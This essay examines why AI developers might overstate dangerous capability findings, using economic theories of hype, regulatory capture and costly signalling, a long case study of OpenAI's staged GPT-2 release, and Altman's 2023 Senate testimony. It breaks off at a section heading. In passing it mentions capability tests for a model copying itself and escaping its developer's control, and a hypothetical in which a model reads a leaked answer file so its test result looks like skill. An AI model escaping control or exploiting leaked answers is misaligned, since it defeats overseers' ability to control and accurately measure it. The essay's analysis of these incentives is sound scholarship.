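# Incentives for AI Developers to Overstate Dangerous Capability Findings

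## What a developer can gain or lose by announcing danger

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their own products for dangerous abilities and publish much of what they find. This practice matters most among frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because these companies sell the models they test, some critics suspect that the alarming results serve as advertising, or as an argument for rules that would hurt competitors. Others suspect that developers withhold findings that would hurt sales. Both suspicions depend on what a company could gain or lose by telling the public that its product is dangerous.

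In a dangerous capability test, testers give a model a harmful task, or a safe imitation of one, and try to draw out the most it can do, a process called elicitation. Some tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. The developer compares the result with a safety threshold, a capability level at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards, and reports the result in a system card, a document published with the model. Many of the safeguards concern the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its refusals. A developer that keeps them private can sell access over the internet and cut off customers who misuse the model.

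In a hypothetical case, a developer asks its new model to break into a copy of a company's computer network, and the model succeeds in six of ten attempts with no human help. The developer's policy names unaided attacks of this kind as a threshold, so the developer tightens security around the model's weights, screens its customers and reports the six successes in the system card. In its press release, the developer announces a model that can attack real companies.

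### Four complaints that share one word

Critics who doubt such a press release usually call it hype. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. That definition concerns only evidence, but in ordinary use the word also covers motives and profits. The essay *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* criticizes the word for mixing technical questions with political and economic ones. Applied to the invented press release, "hype" can stand for four different complaints.

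The finding may be false. The model may never have broken in, or the testers may have given it the password and left that out of the system card. Outright deception does occur in the industry, though the case Thais cites concerns skill rather than danger. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, to get better figures for its marketing.

The finding may be true but overemphasized. The six successes happened, but the copied network ran outdated software and nobody was defending it. The system card mentions this near the end, and the press release omits it. A reader comes away believing the danger is greater than the test established, even though every number is right.

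A developer may also use a true finding to gain an advantage. Without overstating anything, it can describe the test fairly, including its limits, and then cite it to legislators while asking for a licensing rule that small competitors cannot afford. Critics object to the timing and purpose, but the fact that the developer profits is not evidence that the model is harmless.

Finally, a developer may overstate danger by mistake. For example, if testers leave a file with the answers on the machine and the model reads it, they may take the result for skill and sincerely warn the public of a danger that does not exist.

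Each complaint calls for different evidence. If outsiders repeat the test and get no successes, they have shown that the finding is false, but they still cannot tell whether the developer lied or made an error. Comparing the press release with the system card shows undue emphasis. Lobbying records and the timing of a share sale can suggest a motive, but not whether the finding is true. Some danger claims cannot be checked by any of these methods. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises that lie so far ahead that nobody can check them now. A warning that some later system may end civilisation is equally uncheckable now, whereas a claim about what an existing model did in a test can in principle be checked.

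An executive can believe a warning and also benefit from it. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. He had no chatbot to sell that year, so it is harder to argue that he invented his later warnings for marketing, though business may still influence how he words and times them.

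### Danger as advertisement

The same skill often makes a model both dangerous and useful. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software can find it for the bank or for a thief, so a developer that reports the danger also shows how useful the product is. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. The article responds to a departing Anthropic researcher who had insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Companies that ask investors for huge sums need to be selling an extremely powerful technology, and few claims suggest more power than the ability to cause extinction.

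Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, list further benefits that companies get from talk of extinction. It encourages investment, draws attention away from complaints about copyright, surveillance and low pay, and helps companies recruit by making the work sound important. They also say that media companies profit, since dramatic stories attract readers. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied company websites, statements by prominent technologists and *New York Times* articles, and found that technologists and the press had similarly fed each other's excitement over chatbots. A developer with a frightening result therefore gets much of its publicity free.

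In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel named part of this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that lives off hype and adds to it. The critic accepts the seller's account of what a product can do but replaces the promised benefits with horrors. Thais cites Vinsel in observing that critics, like developers, describe AI in magical or superhuman language. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers on present-day harms have used "criti-hype" to dismiss people who worry about catastrophe, along with "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". Vinsel was writing about critics, however, and applying the word to developers changes its meaning. An outside critic who exaggerates a product's powers helps the seller by accident, but a seller that issues the warning itself benefits from its own claim, which raises the question of intent.

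Writers on whether warnings make people want a thing more most often cite research on television. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested two theories about warning labels on violent programmes. The "tainted fruit" theory holds that a label puts viewers off by implying that the programme may harm them, and the "forbidden fruit" theory that it attracts them by challenging their freedom to watch. *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, by Wren, summarises their three experiments. The first varied the label and its source, and found that warnings raised interest in violent programmes, most of all when they came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health. The second used a questionnaire to measure reactance, the tendency to resist threats to one's freedom, asking people, for instance, whether instructions tend to make them do the reverse.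 People who scored high were especially drawn to programmes with warnings. The third found that a label that only informed viewers ("this film contains some violence") raised interest less than one that also advised "viewer discretion".

The third result is the most useful for AI. An announcement that a model is too dangerous for the public resembles the advisory label because it tells people what they may not have, while a table of test scores in a system card resembles the informative label. If the television results carry over, the same finding should attract more interest in such an announcement than in a table of scores.

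These experiments may be a poor guide to how companies respond to AI developers' warnings. They measured people's desire to watch a programme, whereas a company choosing software has concerns other than thrills. The strongest effect came from warnings by a government authority with nothing to sell, whereas a developer warns about its own product, and buyers may take that into account. Reactions also vary by audience. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) cites an overview in which age ratings and content warnings attracted children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 but may have put off those under 8. The experiments make it plausible that a warning can increase sales, but they do not measure how much an AI developer's warning would increase sales to a hospital or a bank.

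Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, offers a different mechanism in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She points to studies going back to the 1940s in which an argument was more persuasive when the speaker also admitted its weaknesses, particularly if the audience was educated or sceptical. By this reasoning, a developer that volunteers bad news seems honest, which makes its good news more believable. The comparison is imperfect because "our model is too powerful" is also a boast. Announcing a danger works as advertising when the danger comes from a skill. A report that a model confidently gives wrong medical advice also describes a danger, but it would not help market the model.

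### Rules that burden rivals

A danger claim can also change the law, and economists have studied for decades why a company might welcome a costly rule. Bruce Yandle joined the US government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but discovered that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. He published his explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because the laws shut their competitors for a day. The regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer.

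Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often where there is a real public concern, such as alcohol, and the proposed solution happens to move money from one group to another. So the theory does not require the Baptists to be insincere. His later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, notes that scholars had by then applied the idea to matters including antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In AI, the two roles can be filled by different parties, such as a worried academic and a large company, or by one company that believes its warnings and would gain from the rules that follow. When rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, writers on regulation call it regulatory capture.

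*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm profits from raising its competitors' costs. In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Raising competitors' costs requires no such loss. Competitors immediately cut their output and the price rises, so the strategy is profitable even if nobody leaves the market. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing its backer almost nothing.

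Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who take its price as given. The demand left over for the dominant firm, after the fringe has sold what it wants to sell, is its residual demand. A rule raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. The rule pays if that price increase exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost. At unchanged output, the increase in price works out as

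price increase = (increase in the fringe's marginal cost) ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f))

where s is the dominant firm's share of the market, e is the elasticity of demand (how readily customers buy less when the price rises) and f is the elasticity of the fringe's supply (how readily small firms change output with price). Take invented figures: a share of 0.6, a demand elasticity of 0.4, a supply elasticity of 1. A safety rule that adds 10 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by 5. If complying costs the dominant firm 2 per unit, it comes out 3 ahead on each unit it sells. With a demand elasticity of 1.6, the price rises by only 2 and the gain disappears. The tactic works on customers who cannot easily do without the product.

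A rule requiring dangerous capability tests fits this account in one respect, because testing costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The tests therefore raise a small developer's average cost more than a large one's. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough increase in average costs makes some small firms leave the market and keeps others from entering. A developer that already runs the tests under its own policy would pay very little extra.

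In other respects, the model fits the AI industry only loosely. Several large companies compete at the frontier, and none of them sets the price for many small ones. In a later working paper, also for the US Federal Trade Commission, Coate and Kleit accepted the theory as valid but found that the facts of two well-known cases did not meet its conditions, and judged its practical uses "extremely limited". The model also counts only profits and the benefit to customers, so it omits the value of a rule that prevented an attack on third parties. If a company that stands to profit from a safety rule supports it, that is a reason to examine how the rule is drafted, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

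### Keeping the weights and selling the access

Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives anyone a free copy and gives competitors something to build on. A developer that wants to withhold its weights for commercial reasons can also benefit from citing danger instead, because it appears responsible while still selling access through its own servers. In 2019, OpenAI cited danger as its reason for initially withholding its language model GPT-2.

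A developer can sell access to a model to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody. Selling to selected customers has recently drawn suspicion, because Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to chosen companies in 2026. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called this "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to sell "a bomb shelter for $100 million" to customers of the seller's choosing. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. That concession carries more weight than his criticism, since a competitor has an obvious interest in criticizing Anthropic.

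A company that never intended to publish its weights loses nothing by withholding them, so observers learn little when it does. Refusing to sell access at all is more informative, because the company gives up revenue.

### What the claim can cost

A developer cannot address a warning to investors and legislators alone. Customers, competitors' lawyers and the families of potential victims hear it too.

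The most obvious cost of announcing danger is lost sales. A developer that withholds a model earns nothing from it after paying to train it, and competitors may release something similar and take the customers. If the developer announces danger but doesn't restrict the model, it loses only the buyers the announcement frightens away.

Announcing a danger can raise or lower a developer's liability. A person who sues over an injury commonly has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a system card that describes the danger is convenient evidence of that. But a clear warning can protect a seller against a buyer who used the product anyway. Staying silent is also risky, because internal test results may come out in court.

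A developer can ask for regulation but does not control its content. Legislators who believe a danger claim may impose a licence requirement, a delay or a ban on the company that made it. Yandle describes regulation as "relief for some and a burden for others", and a company may lose the political contest that decides who gets which. If it loses, the rule raises its own average cost by more than it raises the price, in Salop and Scheffman's terms. Some developers may hope to steer attention towards remote dangers, which Bristow and colleagues say can let a company appear to invite regulation while the technology it already sells escapes it.

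Alarm can also put off some of the product's intended users. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and argues that its makers must persuade people to accept it at work and in their private lives, so his own account poses a problem for the theory that alarm works as advertising. A chief information officer may admire a powerful model and still not want to defend to the board a decision to connect it to the company's payroll system.

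According to Thais, investors who expect quick returns discourage claims of danger, because they reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and how novel their work is and for playing down safety and reliability problems. Thais borrows the term "novelty trap" for this. Investors can therefore reward a company both for publicizing a dangerous capability and for hiding a dangerous defect.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

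A developer can gain or lose by announcing danger, so an outsider wants to know when to believe a warning. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost the speaker nothing and don't commit them to anything. Such messages can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome, as when a developer privately tells a software maker about a flaw that both want fixed. They are much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the message is true.

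A costly signal is an action that would not be worthwhile for someone whose claim was false. The standard illustration is Michael Spence's 1973 account of education. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is. But if able people find a degree easier to earn, only they will think it worth the effort, so the degree identifies them even if it taught them nothing useful. An action that is equally hard or equally easy for everyone does not distinguish true claims from false ones.

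The following example applies this to withheld models, using invented figures. Two companies have each built a model, one harmless and the other dangerous, and only the makers know which is which. Either company can announce that its model is dangerous and withhold it, which brings attention, goodwill and political influence worth 50. Withholding costs each company 80 in sales, but the maker of the dangerous model avoids 60 in expected liability for the harm its model would have done, so its net cost is only 20.

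| | Maker of the harmless model | Maker of the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from announcing danger and withholding | 50 | 50 |
| Sales lost | 80 | 80 |
| Expected liability avoided | 0 | 60 |
| Net result of withholding | −30 | +30 |
| Net result if sales to selected customers cut the loss to 30 | +20 | between +30 and +80 |

If withholding a model means selling it to nobody, only the maker of the dangerous model withholds, because the maker of the harmless one would lose 80 in sales and gain only 50 in attention. Observers can then infer that a withheld model is dangerous. If both companies can still sell to selected customers, the harmless model's maker loses only 30 in sales and finishes 20 ahead by withholding. The maker of the dangerous model does at least as well as before, though how well depends on how much harm the selected customers cause. Both companies therefore withhold,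 and observers can't tell which model is dangerous. The harmless model's maker gains from withholding whenever selected customers bring back more than 30 of the 80 in sales, because it then loses less than the 50 it earns in attention.

Sceptical observers somewhat reduce the incentive to withhold a harmless model. If observers know that half of all such makers have dangerous models, and the reward of 50 shrinks in proportion to their doubt, then universal withholding would bring a reward of only 25. That is less than the 30 that the maker of a harmless model gives up by withholding, so some of these makers would go back to selling openly. The balance is reached when two thirds of the makers of harmless models still withhold. Observers then think a withheld model is 60 per cent likely to be dangerous, and the reward is 30, equal to what those makers give up. Withholding therefore raises observers'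 estimate of danger only from 50 per cent to 60, far short of the certainty in the first case.

The liability figure matters as much as the sales figure. If victims could not recover damages, the 60 would disappear, and withholding would cost the maker of the dangerous model the full 80. Neither company would withhold, so both models would go on sale. What observers can infer from a developer's restraint therefore depends partly on whether courts would have made the developer pay damages if it had released the model.

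Even a costly signal shows only what the developer believes. A company whose testers overlooked the answer file on the machine would expect the liability, accept the lost sales and withhold a harmless model in good faith. Withholding the model also makes the error harder to catch, because outsiders cannot test it. Olson wrote of Mythos that, without insight into the model itself, it was difficult to gauge how far Anthropic's warnings went into scaremongering.

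## GPT-2 and its staged release, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld most of it because it might be dangerous. It published the full model nine months later, after several other groups had built copies, and outsiders could then test it.

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which gave its size as 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages that somebody had thought worth reading, the company collected links from the discussion site Reddit that users had rated at three points or more. GPT-2 used largely the same method as OpenAI's previous model, GPT, with over ten times the parameters and over ten times the data.

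GPT-2 continued whatever opening a user typed. Fortune (2019) printed one example, which began with a report that thieves had stolen a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati. The model added a railway line, a research site and a worried statement from a fictitious Energy Secretary. OpenAI estimated that about half the attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit came out reasonable. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. In one sample that OpenAI chose to publish, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

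### What OpenAI wrote and what the headlines made of it

OpenAI said it was withholding the trained GPT-2 model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version, but not the full model's weights, the dataset or the training code. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was unsure it was right. It expected some researchers to reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first while the field discussed how to publish such research. OpenAI also asked governments to monitor the spread of AI more systematically, and ended its announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs.

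OpenAI reported no tests of misuse to support its warnings about GPT-2. It had run standard language benchmarks and read many samples, but it gave no figures on whether readers believed GPT-2's articles or whether a spammer would save money by using it. OpenAI was therefore warning of danger without a dangerous capability finding. It worded the announcement accordingly, describing the malicious uses as ones it could "imagine", so the text itself is hard to fault for overstatement.

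The phrase that stuck, "too dangerous to release", was stronger than OpenAI's own wording. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, described a flurry of coverage using the phrase about AI research, and that August an IFLScience headline attributed it to the model's creators. Years later, The Decoder's *More OpenAI advances to make ChatGPT seem like a "boring toy"* quoted OpenAI as having said "too dangerous". Those words are not in the February announcement or the posts that accompanied the later releases, though someone at OpenAI may have said something similar in an interview. Still, TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* (2019) shows that an editor could write a headline using the company's own wording. OpenAI had said that it did not know how much harm the model might do, but "too dangerous to release" implied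 that it had reached a conclusion.

### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI gave no release timetable, promising only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not announce a staged release until May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. By November OpenAI was calling it "our original staged release plan". The company published successively larger versions and looked for misuse between releases, while outside researchers could study the bigger models under agreement.

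| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none given | Feared uses, without measurements |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many groups could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Detectors reached low to mid-90s accuracy; more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
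| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A detector caught about 95% of the model's text; no strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI first reported the three smaller model sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them. It published all the credibility scores together in November, so the 6.07 score was not available to justify the May release. For that release, OpenAI relied on its judgement of factors such as how easily different users could get coherent text from each size and how soon others would publish something similar.

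The August release came with more evidence, not all of it reassuring. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had shown people articles written with GPT-2, and 72 per cent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected which of the model's outputs readers saw, so the figure is a poor measure of what the model could do alone. It is a fair guide to what a propagandist could do with the model, since a propagandist would also select from its output. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, and in the same post it released a model more than twice the size of its predecessor.

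OpenAI also explained that its detectors were not good enough, estimating that a usable one would have to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. Such high accuracy is needed because people write so much text. If a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of text, and a machine wrote one post in every hundred, then among 10,000 posts it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote. About five flags in six are therefore false. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, only about one in eleven is.

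OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). It wrote that it was more inclined to publish because the model's Cornell score, 6.91, was only slightly above the 6.72 of the model it had released in August. Judging by these scores, the model OpenAI had withheld for nine months would probably have been only slightly more convincing to readers than the August one.

In another test, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a narrow set of texts). The resulting versions wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, which showed that such misuse was possible. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is limited reassurance, because the owner of a published model cannot see what people do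 with copies of it, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

The published figures also did not measure how much cheaper a deception campaign becomes when a machine does the writing, which mattered most to OpenAI's original warning about deception "at scale". The credibility scores measure how convincing the articles were, but a paid human writer can also produce a convincing fake, so the scores do not measure uplift.

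### The charge of hype

On 15 February 2019, within a day of the GPT-2 announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, summarized the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). They held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason for withholding it was to generate publicity by making it seem too special to release. Howard did not agree with all of this.

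Packt Hub reproduced two sharp comments from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech, told Jack Clark of OpenAI that the company was doing the "opposite of open", spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the episode "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because the work was good, withholding the model inflated its reputation while preventing replication, and the company got to talk about saving the world.

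These critics could point to how OpenAI handled access to the model. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI let a select number of news outlets try a demonstration. Researchers in general had only the small version. Reporters can judge whether a paragraph reads well, but they are less likely to know whether a rival laboratory's model could write one just as good.

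Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, raised the problem of verification in an open letter to OpenAI. The company had chosen both the prompts and the best continuations, and nonsense is harder to notice in a story about talking unicorns. It had not compared GPT-2 with some of the leading published models. Zhang thought none of the samples was good enough for direct misuse. He trusted OpenAI's results because of its record, but warned that other laboratories would make claims nobody could check. One of his objections soon weakened when Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-2, told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's chosen stories.

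Critics and defenders of GPT-2 agreed that it contained no large algorithmic advance, but its results were a jump. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019) cited its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model guesses, was 8.6, while the previous best was 99 and people score 1 or 2. The gain on an easier test, built from Wikipedia articles, was small (17.48 against 18.3), and a few per cent of that test's data overlapped with GPT-2's training text. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems recalled searching a model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and described being shocked by GPT-2's unicorn story.

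GPT-2 could have been dangerous without being novel, since an old method with more data can do new harm. Its lack of novelty affected whether withholding it would work, because if building such a model mainly required money and text, anyone with both could catch up.

Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI little in lost sales. TechCentral.ie described it in February 2019 as a non-profit research company, and ChatGPT was more than three years away. By the reasoning on costly signals, observers should therefore have learned little from its restraint. The decision mainly hurt OpenAI's standing among academics. In return, OpenAI gained attention, an audience for its views on policy, and perhaps some job applicants. It eventually gave the weights away, which counts against one version of the charge, that danger was a pretext for keeping valuable weights private. The release isn't evidence against a publicity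 motive, since the headlines had come in February.

### The defence: practising on an easy case

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, accepted that GPT-2 probably wouldn't "break the internet" but defended OpenAI's decision to withhold it. He argued that the field needed to debate publication while mistakes would still do little harm, and to have some expectations in place before harder cases arrived. He expected a copy to appear online within months whatever OpenAI did. In a section on law titled "Legislation Needs Hype", he argued that refusing to release a model had more emotional force than promising to release it once better laws existed. He therefore accepted that the refusal was partly for show, and thought that was useful.

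Howard was undecided about withholding the model. He compared an unannounced release to a zero-day attack in computer security, where somebody publishes or exploits a flaw before anyone can prepare a defence, so a delay of a couple of months seemed worthwhile to him. But he estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000, perhaps double with trial and error, which a government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford. Withholding the model would mostly exclude small organizations, including those that might use it to detect fakes.

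There is evidence that the concern predated the model. Nearly a year earlier, OpenAI had written in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. Howard pointed out that Miles Brundage, lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that urged researchers to consider misuse in advance, was working at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision. Brundage later became the company's head of policy research. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and had been writing about AI risk for some years, also signed the announcement.

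Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed the year's debate and found that reactions had divided by profession. Many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate effort to create hype and a blow to academic openness. People in AI policy and governance were largely positive because they appreciated an attempt to develop norms for publishing research that others could use harmfully, "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Both groups could therefore believe that GPT-2 was fairly harmless. The researchers concluded that OpenAI should have published it, while the policy people thought a fairly harmless model was a good one to try out such norms on.

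The start-up Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed OpenAI in staging the release of their own models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long academic survey, describes OpenAI's motive as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also warns that when the developer decides who gets early access, a tester may fear losing it by publishing unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board choose the testers. OpenAI picked its own research partners in 2019, so their findings on GPT-2 are not fully independent confirmation.

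### Two master's students and a borrowed computer

In late August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, two master's students in computer science at Brown University published a replica of the full-sized GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no previous experience with language modelling. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they had adapted the code of Grover, a University of Washington team's model, and rebuilt the training data by following Reddit links as OpenAI had done. They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google gave them free. Howard had reached the same figure in February. Their model's scores were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They had written to OpenAI's researchers several times for details of the original, without success.

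They released the model, arguing that delaying release works only if a model is hard to copy, and that they had just shown this one was not. They added that many other people could also copy it, and that defenders needed strong language models to detect machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had built his own version of GPT-2 earlier in the summer. He reported in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money, and had used Google's machines for free. He had to guess at unpublished parts of OpenAI's training procedure, so the complaint about obstructed replication had some substance. He planned to release his model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking with OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private, according to CSET.

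Withholding GPT-2 delayed a public copy of the full model by about six months, and persuasion was enough to stop one person from releasing the copy he had built. Withholding the model did not stop groups with research budgets from building similar ones. By August, OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Staged release also works only if the unreleased version doesn't leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its maker offered it online and before their planned publication.

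The students' dataset stayed in use longer than the model. Facebook used it to develop the language model RoBERTa, and OpenAI built its November detector for GPT-2 output on RoBERTa. The detector therefore drew on two students' reconstruction of data that OpenAI had declined to publish. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported about 1.2 million downloads of the dataset in one month of that year.

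### The feared harms, and OpenAI's second thoughts

No evidence has emerged that GPT-2 caused any of the harms OpenAI listed. The model was too erratic, and its text tended to fall into non sequiturs after a few paragraphs. In November 2019, OpenAI predicted that misuse would become more likely as such systems grew more reliable and coherent, and later events supported this at least in part. In a comment on open weights to the US government's telecommunications agency, OpenAI said that hostile groups had used its models, including GPT-4, released in 2023, to assist offensive cyber operations. It added that it could cut these users off only because the models ran on its own servers. However, OpenAI has an interest in keeping its best weights private, and its account concerns hacking, which overlaps with the fears of 2019 mainly in phishing. The account does not show that the predicted flood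 of fake news arrived.

People who worked on the release have since drawn different lessons from it. Clark, by then at Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that future events and their severity are hard to predict, which is a problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. He added that governments rarely give back the powers they receive. He still stood by the 2019 request that governments monitor AI systematically, according to Willison (2024).

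In 2025 OpenAI published an account of its safety philosophy that cited GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution. It said the company had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and so had practised by treating the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, called this a rewriting of history. He wrote on X that the GPT-2 decision did not assume a sudden leap, that the company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned, and that many security experts had thanked it. He suspected that the new account was meant to help establish a rule under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worried that people would remember only that OpenAI had looked silly, without understanding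 exactly why the decision was a mistake.

On 26 April 2026, Sam Altman recalled in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it wasn't sure how they would affect society. "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry", he wrote, but it had led the company to discover iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. He calls this one of the most important things OpenAI has figured out. In 2025, the company had presented its handling of GPT-2 as the approach that iterative deployment replaced. Altman's account is closer to Brundage's, except on whether the worry was justified.

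Altman judges GPT-2's staged release by how things turned out, but a precaution against an uncertain harm can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. His company also sells AI models, and that same year he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing for holding back Claude Mythos Preview. He used GPT-2 to illustrate a principle he calls adaptability, under which OpenAI may change its rules as it learns more. In the same post, he warns that extremely capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen.

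## Danger claims and the case for regulating AI, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate companies like his. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what reforms they would make if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also asked for audits by independent experts and safety standards based on dangerous capability tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. A model would have had to pass the tests before release, so dangerous capability findings would have determined which models a company could legally sell.

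Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, but he would prefer to list capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He proposed lighter rules for start-ups, individual researchers and open-source developers working on less capable models. When another senator asked what could go wrong with an agency to regulate AI, Altman mentioned slowing American companies until China overtook them, and burdening small firms with rules that only a company like OpenAI could handle. He said the pressure "should be on us" and on Google and the few others in the lead.

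Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, with rules that appear strict, achieve little and keep out "the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Altman asked whether they couldn't already sue, and said he would welcome clearer laws. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. IBM also had a commercial interest in this position, since it sells AI tools to other businesses, and rules on uses would put much of the burden on the businesses that deploy them.

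Altman's proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do that day. He also rejected a six-month pause in training. He could have taken these positions and still been sincere about his fears. Marcus, sitting next to him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about those fears was "very apparent physically".

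Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It was a danger claim but not a dangerous capability finding, because it reported no test. It also proposed no law, but critics read it alongside the testimony as the justification for the licence Altman wanted.

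### The capture charge and the replies

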